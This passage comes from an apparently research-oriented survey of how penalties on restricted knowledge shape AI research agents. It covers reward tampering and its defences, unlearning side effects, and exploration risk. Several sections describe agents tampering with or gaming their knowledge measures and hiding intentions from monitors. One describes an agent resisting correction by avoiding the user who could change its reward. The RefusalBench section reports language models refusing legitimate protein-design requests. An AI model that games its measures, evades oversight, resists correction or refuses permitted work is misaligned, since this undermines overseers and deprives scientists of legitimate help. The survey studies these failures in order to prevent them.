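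The motive to tamper in this experiment came from the reward for apples, not from the penalty, so the result doesn't show how that motive grows with λ. But it suggests that a knowledge measure's accuracy on earlier agents is a poor predictor of its accuracy on an agent whose reward depends on that measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists similar behavior in language-model agents, which may hide their intentions from the people or models monitoring them.

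Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. Designers could do the same with a second knowledge measure that never affects the agent's reward. This is a good use of an imperfect measure, but it can fail if the agent has learned to pass the first measure in a way that the second also fails to detect.

An external test may work without showing the agent its score. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) studied language-model agents that repeatedly revise their work while an external test accepts or rejects each revision. Returning only the verdict, without the numerical results, made little difference to the share of wasted cycles, which was 0.50 in one version and 0.56 in the other. This is weak evidence because each version was run only three times. If the result holds up, designers could hide a knowledge measure's exact readings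 from the agent, which would make the measure's boundaries harder to learn.

### Fixing the measure in advance

The agent can't distort a measure that was fixed before it started. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes a related idea, current-reward-function optimization, in which an agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. Like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described, this agent has no reason to install a more generous reward function, but it may also resist correction. In one example, it avoids the user who could change its reward function and keeps gathering rocks.

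Designers may prefer a measure that keeps learning what people want restricted. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this is safe. Its example is a child who will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. The same is true of a research agent that can choose whether a strict or a lenient reviewer rules on its results.

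A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does changes the expected outcome. This condition is too weak to stop the agent from manipulating the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if the other side wins. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but an agent that swaps will earn its reward by losing, which is far easier.

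The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. What counts as restricted then depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't change, as when both parents are certain to agree and the child just finds out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. However, designers must decide in advance, for every way the world might be, which facts would make a subject restricted. Any gaps in a fixed measure also remain, and an agent can exploit them without tampering with anything.

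Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, fix something less demanding. Their agent makes two predictions about the state s that an action would lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that its reward sensor will show r, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the state deserves, given the agent's beliefs about its true goal. The agent may take an action only if

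$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state the action might produce. An agent that has rigged its sensor is certain of seeing the maximum but not certain of deserving it, so the rule excludes the rigging. Designers don't need to list the forbidden actions.

A version for restricted knowledge would compare the reading the agent expects from the measure with what it expects to learn. If the agent plans to run Direct with the measure disabled, it expects a reading of zero and a gain of 8 bits, so the rule excludes the plan. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to specify the agent's starting beliefs robustly. Here, those beliefs would have to include a sound idea of what counts as restricted.

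### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

If a supervisor scored each action from the agent's description before the agent carried it out, the agent couldn't use that action to tamper with its score. Stopping for approval at each step is impractical, so Uesato and colleagues developed decoupled approval, which separates carrying out actions from scoring them in another way. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the feedback on the second.

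Suppose the agent can run Near, which the supervisor scores at 6, or Edit, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. Under ordinary training, Edit receives 10 and beats Near. Under decoupled approval, if the agent carries out Edit half the time, the extra 10 is added to half of all scores, whichever action is being scored. Near then averages 11 and Edit averages 5, so Near still scores 6 higher.

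In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the supervisor's true score, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability that the agent picks k. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The term ∇log π(k) is the adjustment that makes k more likely. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so these adjustments average to zero and the last term vanishes. The split into two terms is valid only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

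In the apple experiment, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% of episodes to 6% with one learning algorithm and from 26% to 12% with another. The 6% rate matches the rate when reward was out of reach. Returns rose slightly with the first algorithm and clearly with the second. The supervisor was a program that knew the true rewards and did not try to punish tampering. *REALab* (2020), which describes the test environment, cautions that the environment offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world does.

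The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It is certainly too strong for the most tempting distortion of a knowledge measure, an edit that makes restricted bits count as permitted. This edit raises Direct's score by 8(1 + λ) and leaves Safe's unchanged. At a penalty rate of 1, Direct goes from −7 to 9 and Near from 5.2 to 6.8. Decoupling still gives some protection, because the edit affects feedback only on steps where the agent makes it. Direct would overtake Near only if the agent made the edit on more than 85% of steps, or 69% for an indifferent agent. The dangerous case is an action that specifically raises the score for questions about itself, because training would make that action increasingly common.

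Decoupled approval also requires the supervisor to forecast how much restricted knowledge each experiment would reveal, because the agent may never run the experiments being scored. *MONA* similarly requires that approval not draw on the observed consequences of an action, and found that agents could again learn multi-step cheating when approval did draw on them. A reading of the agent's memory after an experiment is one of those consequences, so with either method designers have to replace the reading with a forecast, which may be poor on a subject where little is known. The agent also still has an incentive to make its proposals look better to the supervisor than they are.

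### Scoring consequences instead of counting bits

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended research on side effects, which had mostly dealt with physical damage such as broken vases, to changes in knowledge. It defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what someone knows or believes that the AI's objective didn't explicitly call for. The change may be a false belief, a loss of knowledge, or a true belief that does harm.

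Their method doesn't measure knowledge at all. A robot completes its task, and then a person who has seen only part of what happened tries to complete another. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[V(h,s)]$$

where V is the return the person can expect, s is the true state of the world and h is what the person has observed. The history h determines what the person will do, and s determines how it will turn out. A mistaken belief lowers V without the robot having to represent the belief.

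They tested this in a small simulated kitchen. The person couldn't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot. For comparison, they trained one robot with no extra reward and another with an extra reward that assumed the person could see everything. The numbers show how much return the person lost:

| Situation | No extra reward | Assumes full view | Klassen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
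| Person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks one cupboard | Task fails | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open cupboard reveals expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The last case is the closest to restricted knowledge. The robot closes the cupboard because the person would otherwise see the food, eat it without knowing it had expired, and fall ill. The robot has no action for telling the person that the food is bad, so keeping them ignorant is the best it can do.

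Klassen and colleagues demonstrated the method in a setting built to suit it. They wrote the person's possible strategies by hand and gave the robot a full view of the kitchen. They acknowledge that the method can't penalize a false belief that does no harm to the person's task, and that it has trouble with tasks whose purpose is to learn something. The method also concerns what other people know, and none of the experiments penalized the robot for its own knowledge.

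A designer could still borrow the idea by penalizing an agent according to how much its results would help someone who wanted to misuse them. Restricted bits useless to that person would add no penalty, and one decisive bit could add a large one, which fits the danger better than a fixed penalty per bit. Storing the knowledge under another label wouldn't lower the penalty if the misuser could still exploit it. But the designer would have to replace the handwritten strategies for the kitchen with a model of what a misuser could do with each possible result, and building that model requires much of the knowledge the restriction is meant to contain.

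## Does a penalty drive agents away from legitimate science nearby?

Even when nobody distorts the knowledge measure, an averse agent can keep its penalty low by avoiding any experiment that might reveal something restricted, including some that are good science.

### When the agent gives up on Near

An averse agent scores Near at 6 − 0.8λ and Safe at 3. If the agent has no way to switch off the channel that carries the restricted result, it abandons Near for Safe when

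$$6 - 0.8\lambda < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > \frac{3}{0.8} = 3.75$$

The general rule has the same form. Let G be the permitted knowledge the agent forgoes by choosing the safer experiment, p the chance that the riskier experiment reveals restricted knowledge, and R the number of restricted bits it would then reveal. With v at zero, the agent retreats when

$$\lambda > \frac{G}{pR}$$

For Near, G = 3, p = 0.1 and R = 8. An experiment with a 1% chance of revealing 80 restricted bits would have the same threshold, because p and R affect it only through their product. A positive v raises the threshold by v, so the agent with v = 0.75 stayed on Near up to a rate of 4.5.

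In this rule, p is the agent's own estimate. If the agent wrongly believes that Near has a 30% chance of revealing the restricted bits, it retreats at a rate of 1.25. Such errors are most likely in a new field, where the agent has little experience to base an estimate on and often the most to learn.

Errors in the knowledge measure also make an averse agent retreat at a lower penalty rate. Suppose the measure counts a tenth of Near's permitted bits as restricted but makes no such errors on Safe, which is further from the restricted subject. An indifferent agent scores Near at 5.4 and still prefers it to Safe by a wide margin. An averse agent expects 1.4 bits to count as restricted, scores Near at 5.4 − 1.4λ, and retreats to Safe once λ reaches about 1.7. An indifferent agent would retreat only if the measure miscounted more than half of Near's permitted bits.

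### A larger safety margin costs more science

Raising λ by one unit lets designers underestimate v by one more unit before the agent turns to Direct, but it also pushes more experiments past their retreat thresholds.

Suppose a laboratory has five projects. In each, the agent can run a risky experiment that yields 6 permitted bits or a safe one that yields 3. The risky experiments reveal 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 restricted bits on average, which puts their retreat thresholds at 1, 2, 3.75, 7.5 and 15. If v turns out to be zero in all five projects, the results are:

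| Penalty rate λ | Keeps the agent off Direct for v up to | Risky experiments abandoned | Permitted bits | Expected restricted bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 30 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 1 | 27 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 2 | 24 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.69 | 3 | 21 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10.69 | 4 | 18 | 0.2 |

Each retreat loses 3 permitted bits but prevents fewer restricted ones than the last. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 prevents 3 restricted bits, while raising it from 5 to 10 prevents only 0.4. Designers who only wanted to reduce restricted discoveries would stop early, but those who also worry about a large v have to keep raising λ, and they lose more permitted science whether or not v is large.

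### One fact implies another

The rule matters more because the agent probably can't study most subjects without some chance of learning something restricted. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. The mathematician could find out by adding up the digits, by noticing that 300 and 33 are both multiples of 3, or by reading in a table that 331 is the 67th prime and 337 the 68th, so there is no prime between them. These rules and tables are also useful for studying other numbers.

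The mathematician could know the rules and never apply them to 333. But it can't skip only the calculations that would reveal the answer, because it would need the answer to know which ones those are. So it has to avoid every test of 333 and every longer calculation that might include one.

An agent loses much more by giving up a rule altogether. Suppose the test for divisibility by 3 provides 20 permitted bits and would certainly reveal the one restricted bit. An averse agent learns the test at any penalty rate below 20 and gives it up at any rate above 20. If the agent can't make an exception for 333, no penalty rate lets it learn the test without also learning the restricted bit.

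### What unlearning does to neighboring knowledge

Nobody appears to have measured how far a penalty on knowledge drives an agent away from neighboring fields. The closest measurements come from machine unlearning, where researchers have tested what else a model loses along with the target knowledge. These experiments show how closely subjects are linked in a language model, but not whether an agent would avoid neighboring fields, because the model doesn't choose what to study.

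Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether those ties cause the losses. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. For part of the training, biology articles could change only a small reserved portion of the network, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with that portion switched off. The share of training done this way ranged from none to all across the six models, and models with a larger share represented biology more separately.

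They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict biology text badly while it keeps practicing on other text. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) pushes the model's parameters away from their original values during the same kind of practice. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on biology text and holds it steady on the rest. The table shows how much more the least separated model lost than the most separated ones, when both had forgotten the same amount of biology:

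| Method | Loss on unrelated subjects | Loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | More, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

RMU did very little damage to begin with, so its result is less dramatic than it looks. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than the separation. Still, the results on unrelated subjects go in the same direction for all three methods. If the finding carries over to agents, designers could reduce the retreat from legitimate science by building an agent that keeps the restricted subject separate from neighboring ones.

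Unlearning damages knowledge close to the target more than unrelated knowledge. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics and used three methods to make two language models forget each set. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After Llama-3.1-8B was made to forget a set by gradient ascent, its perplexity was 5.2 times the original on the target passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on unrelated topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods.

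Gradient ascent is the harshest of the three methods because it does nothing to protect other knowledge. The other two raised perplexity on the target by 65% at most. Su and colleagues also gave the Llama model a multiple-choice quiz after gradient ascent. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on unrelated topics. The last two figures are close, so the quiz is weak evidence that gradient ascent harms knowledge of the same topic more than knowledge of unrelated topics.

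*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives better evidence for that effect, in image classifiers. It compares classifiers that have unlearned some pictures with classifiers that never saw them. The two differ most on pictures that the network represents similarly to the forgotten ones, and the paper explains mathematically why several common unlearning methods cause this.

A model can lose a lot of neighboring knowledge while its general test scores barely change. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) examined a model from which earlier researchers had removed hazardous biology knowledge with the unlearning method RMU. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had dropped only from 58.5% to 57.4%. Ko and colleagues then wrote 105 harmless questions around keywords from the removed material, and a second language model graded the answers from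 1 to 10. It gave a 1 to 45.7% of the answers, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, and to none of the original model's answers.

The paper's headline figure of 98.7% is less informative. It comes from 75 questions that a search program had selected because the model failed on them, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model fails.

Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in a model that had unlearned harmful answers about drugs and weapons. Retraining it on the questions it had failed raised its average grade on harmless neighboring questions from about 3.5 to over 7. But harmful answers came back in 10% of cases with one training method and 90% with another.

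In *What Should LLMs Forget*, the unlearning study most similar to an aversion design, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train language models to forget facts such as the title of Stephen King's first novel. The model lost a point for each word that revealed a target fact and gained a point for words of refusal. The rewards were reversed on questions about related facts it was supposed to keep. Even so, its score on those questions fell from 87.6 to between 61 and 66, depending on the learning algorithm. A model trained only to refuse scored 77.9, so refusals probably account for part of the fall.

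When Xu and colleagues gave the model more practice on the closest related facts, its score recovered to about 68 with one algorithm and 71 with the other, and it still forgot the target facts almost as thoroughly as before. This experiment penalized the model for stating a fact, whereas aversion penalizes an agent for acquiring it. But the experiment shows the effect of a penalty on one set of facts spreading to others, even though the model was rewarded for getting those right.

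*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) suggests why this happens with dangerous subjects in particular. A request to check a security patch and a request to exploit the same flaw use much the same vocabulary, and a language model processes them alike until its later layers. Ronchetti claims to have cut the share of hazardous requests that one small model answered from 22.5% to 3.9% without harming its answers to matched harmless ones. On another model, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. The paper is a single-author preprint, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

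### A robot hand that stopped touching things

In a robot experiment, a penalty changed what a curious agent chose to do, though the penalty was for force rather than for seeking restricted knowledge. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. The hand earned 1 point for success and lost points for sudden increases in force.

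A simulated hand trained on the task reward alone learned quickly but struck the block hard. Adding the penalty made it avoid all contact, and it never learned the task. Pressing gently would have scored higher than touching nothing, but the agent never discovered this because it incurred the penalty before it had ever earned the reward.

Adding a general curiosity reward did not help. Huang and colleagues rewarded the agent for movements that its model of the hand and block predicted badly. The agent could earn that reward without touching the block, and when they trained it without a task, it mostly tried unusual hand positions. A curious agent with a penalty on one subject could likewise learn about something else.

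With a narrower curiosity reward, the agent learned the task as fast as an agent with no penalty, and pressed more gently. It received this reward for failing to predict the penalty itself, mainly when the penalty was small. Huang and colleagues repeated the simulations with five random seeds and found a similar pattern in three runs on a real robot hand.

An agent can retreat in this way even when λ is far below the threshold of 3.75, because that threshold applies to an agent that knows Near's average score. Suppose an agent with v at zero learns by trial and gets the restricted result the first time it runs Near. It scores 6 − 8λ, which is less than Safe's 3 whenever λ exceeds 0.375. If it always repeats whatever has scored best so far, it will never run Near again.

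The robot's remedy, rewarding the agent for learning to predict its penalty, would be risky for restricted knowledge because it would reward the agent for finding out exactly what the knowledge measure counts. The agent would need to know this to get around the measure.

In another version of the task, the gradual impact penalty made agents less likely to avoid the block. The block broke if the force jumped by more than 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt and lost the agent half a point, while success earned 5 points. With only these rewards, the agent broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Agents that also had the impact penalty learned the task better, because they could learn about the force limit from even small impacts. Similarly, a penalty that grows with each bit of restricted information might drive an agent away less than shutting the project down at the first restricted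 discovery.

### Refusals and regulations

Language models already refuse legitimate biology requests, some far more often than others. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, all for legitimate research. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the target. In one set, the task was to design a protein that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a staphylococcus toxin.

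The models refused about 30% of requests overall, and refused more often when the target was more dangerous. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Requests about harmless human proteins made up a third of the total, so the strictest model must have refused more than four in five of them. The spread between models suggests that how often a model refuses depends at least as much on its developer's choices as on the subject.

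Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling dangerous targets from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability by subtracting each model's refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 79 percentage points, but ranked seventh in total refusals. Nine of the 18 leading models also answered some of the riskiest requests partially, with omissions and caveats, which a count of refusals misses.

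Weidener and colleagues all work for one company and say they had run into such refusals in practice before they built the test. Many refusals may come from filters around a model, as they suspect for Anthropic's models, where 99.8% of refusals cited safety policy. A filter that blocks answers is different from an agent that avoids a field because of a penalty in its reward, but the result is much the same for a scientist who needs help with a harmless protein.

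Some evidence also comes from human researchers, although it concerns the restricted subjects more than neighboring ones. Since 2002, the United States has regulated work on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents. *Pathogen Security* reports a study by Dias and colleagues that measured the number of research papers per million dollars of funding. For anthrax, the number fell from 17 before 2002 to 3 afterward, and for Ebola it fell from 14 to 6. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used as a comparison, it fell from 26 to 17.

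The total number of papers on the two regulated pathogens nevertheless rose, and so did funding. In terms of the retreat rule, the regulations may have acted like a higher λ and the extra funding like a higher G, so researchers stayed. Dias and colleagues admit that their data are weak, and *Pathogen Security* points out that not all of the rise in costs can be attributed to the regulations, because the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research being done.

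### When a retreat is worth the price

An agent may be right to leave Near. Let h be the harm, measured in permitted bits, that designers expect from one restricted bit. Near is then worth 6 − 0.8h to them and Safe is worth 3, so they should want the agent to retreat once h exceeds 3.75. If v is zero and λ equals h, the agent retreats exactly when the designers would want it to.

The problem arises when designers raise λ above h to protect against an unknown v. If h is 2 and they set λ at 5, the agent gives up an experiment worth 4.4 for one worth 3, a loss of 1.4. The opposite error can be worse. If h is 10, Near is worth −2, and an indifferent agent runs it anyway and loses 5 compared with Safe.

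The case for retreat is strongest when nobody knows where the dangerous part of a subject begins. Suppose the 8 bits in Near are equally likely to be harmless, with h at 0, or dangerous, with h at 10. Near is then worth 2 on average, so Safe is the better choice, even though half the time the agent gives up 3 permitted bits without avoiding any danger. Yudkowsky allowed for such losses when he wrote that a practical exclusion might not need maximum accuracy about everything else.

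If the designers could first find out whether the bits were dangerous, the agent could run Near when they were harmless and Safe when they weren't, for an average of 4.5. The designers should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.5 permitted bits for a review that settles the question. If the agent retreats in the meantime, they can lower λ later and let it return to Near, whereas the unlearning experiments suggest that removing knowledge it has already acquired could damage the neighboring science as well.

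Delay also does harm, especially when the abandoned research would have led to a vaccine or a test for the same pathogen. Designers may not notice the loss, because an agent's results don't include the experiments it decided against. To help with this, the agent could record, alongside each choice, which experiment it would have picked with λ at zero. People could then review the abandoned experiments and judge whether the penalty was too high.

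## What happens when an indifferent agent discovers restricted knowledge by accident?

An indifferent agent prefers Near to Safe by 6 to 3. It isn't looking for the 8 restricted bits, but it has a 10% chance of discovering them when it chooses Near, and that chance has no effect on either score. Nothing in its objective makes it stop after a few lucky runs.

### A small risk taken many times

If each run of an experiment has a probability p of revealing restricted knowledge, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one discovery in n runs is

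$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For Near, p is 0.1, so the chance of at least one discovery passes 50% on the seventh run, reaches about 65% after ten runs and passes 90% after 22.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot can take a direct route in 10 time steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone in a crowd destroys it, or a safe route in 20. A robot that always takes the direct route has a less than even chance of surviving 69 trips, and its destruction ends all later deliveries, even though halving the time for a 1% risk looks worthwhile on any one trip. A restricted discovery is also hard to reverse, and the agent can't make up for it by doing well on the next experiment.

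The 65% figure holds only if the runs are independent. If the discovery depends on a property of the sample, and the agent uses the same sample ten times, the risk stays at 10%.

At a penalty rate of 1, an averse agent still prefers Near to Safe and faces the same 65% risk as an indifferent agent. It avoids the risk only at rates high enough to make it retreat to Safe or switch off the restricted channel.

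### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that the risk grows to a certainty for some agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because it could do no better from there.

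The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with some fixed minimum probability. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction.

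To see why, suppose the agent runs some experiment n times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after run n + 1. In that world, the agent would fall short of the optimum forever by not trying again. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to try again. This holds for every n, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If each try has probability at least ε of causing the event, the chance that it still hasn't happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

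One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he would never know. An asymptotically optimal agent that kept getting the chance would eventually have to jump.

If the event is acquiring the restricted knowledge, the theorem applies to an averse agent as much as to an indifferent one. An asymptotically optimal agent with a penalty for acquiring it in its reward would still try everything, because in some possible world the next try leads to maximal reward forever. The theorem is therefore an argument against exploring this thoroughly. The result also looks less bleak for knowledge than for survival. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. But designers want restricted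 knowledge to be inaccessible, and a barrier outside the agent could make it so.

### How far the theorem applies in practice

BayesExp and Inq, which explore to gain information, are both asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues tested them, along with a third such agent, in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps, while an agent that left exploration to a mentor avoided them.

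AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 up to some unknown time and 1 afterward, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action giving 0 forever rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the reward it would give up.

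A curious agent could stop running Near for the same reason, once it expected Near to yield too little permitted knowledge. If the agent is indifferent, the chance of discovering restricted knowledge doesn't affect that decision.

The difficulty extends beyond asymptotic optimality. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors. This works only if later success can make up for any error. If it can't, an untested action may lead to lasting high or low reward, and the agent can't find out which without taking it. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies agents that can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. An indifferent agent has no reason to abstain from Near, because it doesn't count a restricted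 discovery as a loss.

Language-model agents tend to explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two peers for 50 rounds. They usually settled on one in the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when they had picked the worse one. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes such behavior to optimizing agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. Newer training methods, such as the one in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), are designed to make them explore more. None of these agents comes close to trying everything, so the theorem has little direct bearing on them, but the arithmetic of repeated runs still applies to any agent that keeps choosing Near.

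### When removing the motive is enough

Indifference is safe only if the restricted knowledge is stable, meaning that research aimed at something else does little harm through that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

They draw a parallel with the difference between safety and security in computing. Having to type out a full command to delete a repository makes accidental deletion unlikely, but it doesn't stop an attacker. A secret password protects against both accidents and attackers. Removing an agent's incentive works best for systems that, like the typed command, prevent accidents but not deliberate attempts.

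An agent's ignorance of who took the drug in a blinded trial could be stable in this way. If the list is on another server, an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to come across it, though a determined one might break in. Ignorance of whether 333 is prime is much less stable, because ordinary arithmetic reveals the answer. With Near, the chance of stumbling on the restricted result is one in ten, and the amount of harm depends on what happens to that result.

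Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A single example of ordinary behavior that does harm can refute it, but many harmless examples don't establish it. They consider stability a more reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, or that already withstand competing pressures, as political preferences do.

### The person in the river

Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a small problem. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing itself but opens the short path.

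An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and collects a reward of 10. The other agent's objective treats the person's current position as fixed. While the person is on the short path, a plan to push them aside and take that path scores nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

They then gave the agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it occasionally pushed the person into the river by accident. From then on, the person's present position was in the river, the short path scored 10, and the agent deliberately took it. To judge the results, the researchers also calculated a corrected return, never shown to the agents, that subtracts 11 for a push.

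| Agent | Behavior | Ordinary return | Return on the path-specific objective | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the ordinary and corrected returns differ by 0.53. Since the penalty for a push is 11, the agent must have pushed the person in about 5% of runs.

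After accidentally knocking someone into a river, the agent takes the short path to get ice cream. Farquhar and colleagues think that taking the short path after an accident is often right, because the person is in the river either way. An agent that still took the long path would have a corrected return of only about 0.5. However, the agent's objective also gives it no reason to help the person. The experiment couldn't test whether it would help, because the environment has no action for pulling the person out.

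An indifferent researcher is in the same position after Near has revealed the 8 restricted bits. Suppose those bits would unlock 6 permitted bits in later experiments. Before the discovery, the objective held the agent's restricted knowledge at zero, so the 6 permitted bits didn't count. If the designers freeze that knowledge at its present value, which now includes the discovery, the 6 bits count and the agent pursues them.

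The designers could instead freeze the agent's restricted knowledge as it stood when the project began. The agent would then plan as if it had never made the discovery, and would have no reason to use it. It might also plan poorly, because it would ignore options the discovery had opened. That could waste a useful result in a vaccine project, but ignoring the discovery would be correct in a blinded trial, where an analyst who uses the list spoils the analysis.

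### Recommendations that change people's tastes

Farquhar and colleagues also used a simulated content recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose an article for each user and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click on articles visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst-scoring ones. This process favors networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

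To remove that advantage, the researchers changed the score that decided which networks survived, so that it ignored the networks' influence on users' preferences. They tried three substitutes for the real preferences:

- the preferences users started with
- the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations
- preferences in which each user's favorite topic grew slightly more popular at every step

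Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked marginally better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate. User loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, because it was not treated as delicate.

But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. An earlier remedy moved the networks to new users at every step. This slowed the networks' learning and the drift at first, but eventually made the networks more accurate, so preferences drifted further.

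The researchers adopted the rule that users come to like what they see, so the experiment can't show how common such side effects are outside a simulation. But it does show that where these side effects exist, they remain after the incentive is removed. Where permitted and restricted results occur together, an indifferent agent may even make restricted discoveries more often as its research improves.

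The random recommender suggests a test for stability. Designers could pick a harmless subject, treat it as restricted, and have an agent run randomly chosen experiments in neighboring fields. If even random research uncovers a lot about the subject, removing the agent's motive to study it won't keep the agent ignorant.

### When the agent credits the wrong cause

Correlation can also restore the incentive. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. A beginner who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace may decide the mace is the key to winning and buy one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. To stop the AI from exploiting this, its designers have it predict purchases as if the beginner's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

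Losing to a mace also teaches the beginner something about how to fight with one. Opinion and skill change together in every game the AI sees, so it can't tell which leads to the purchase. The correction works if the AI attributes the purchase to opinion, but if it attributes the purchase to skill, it keeps matching beginners with mace-wielding opponents.

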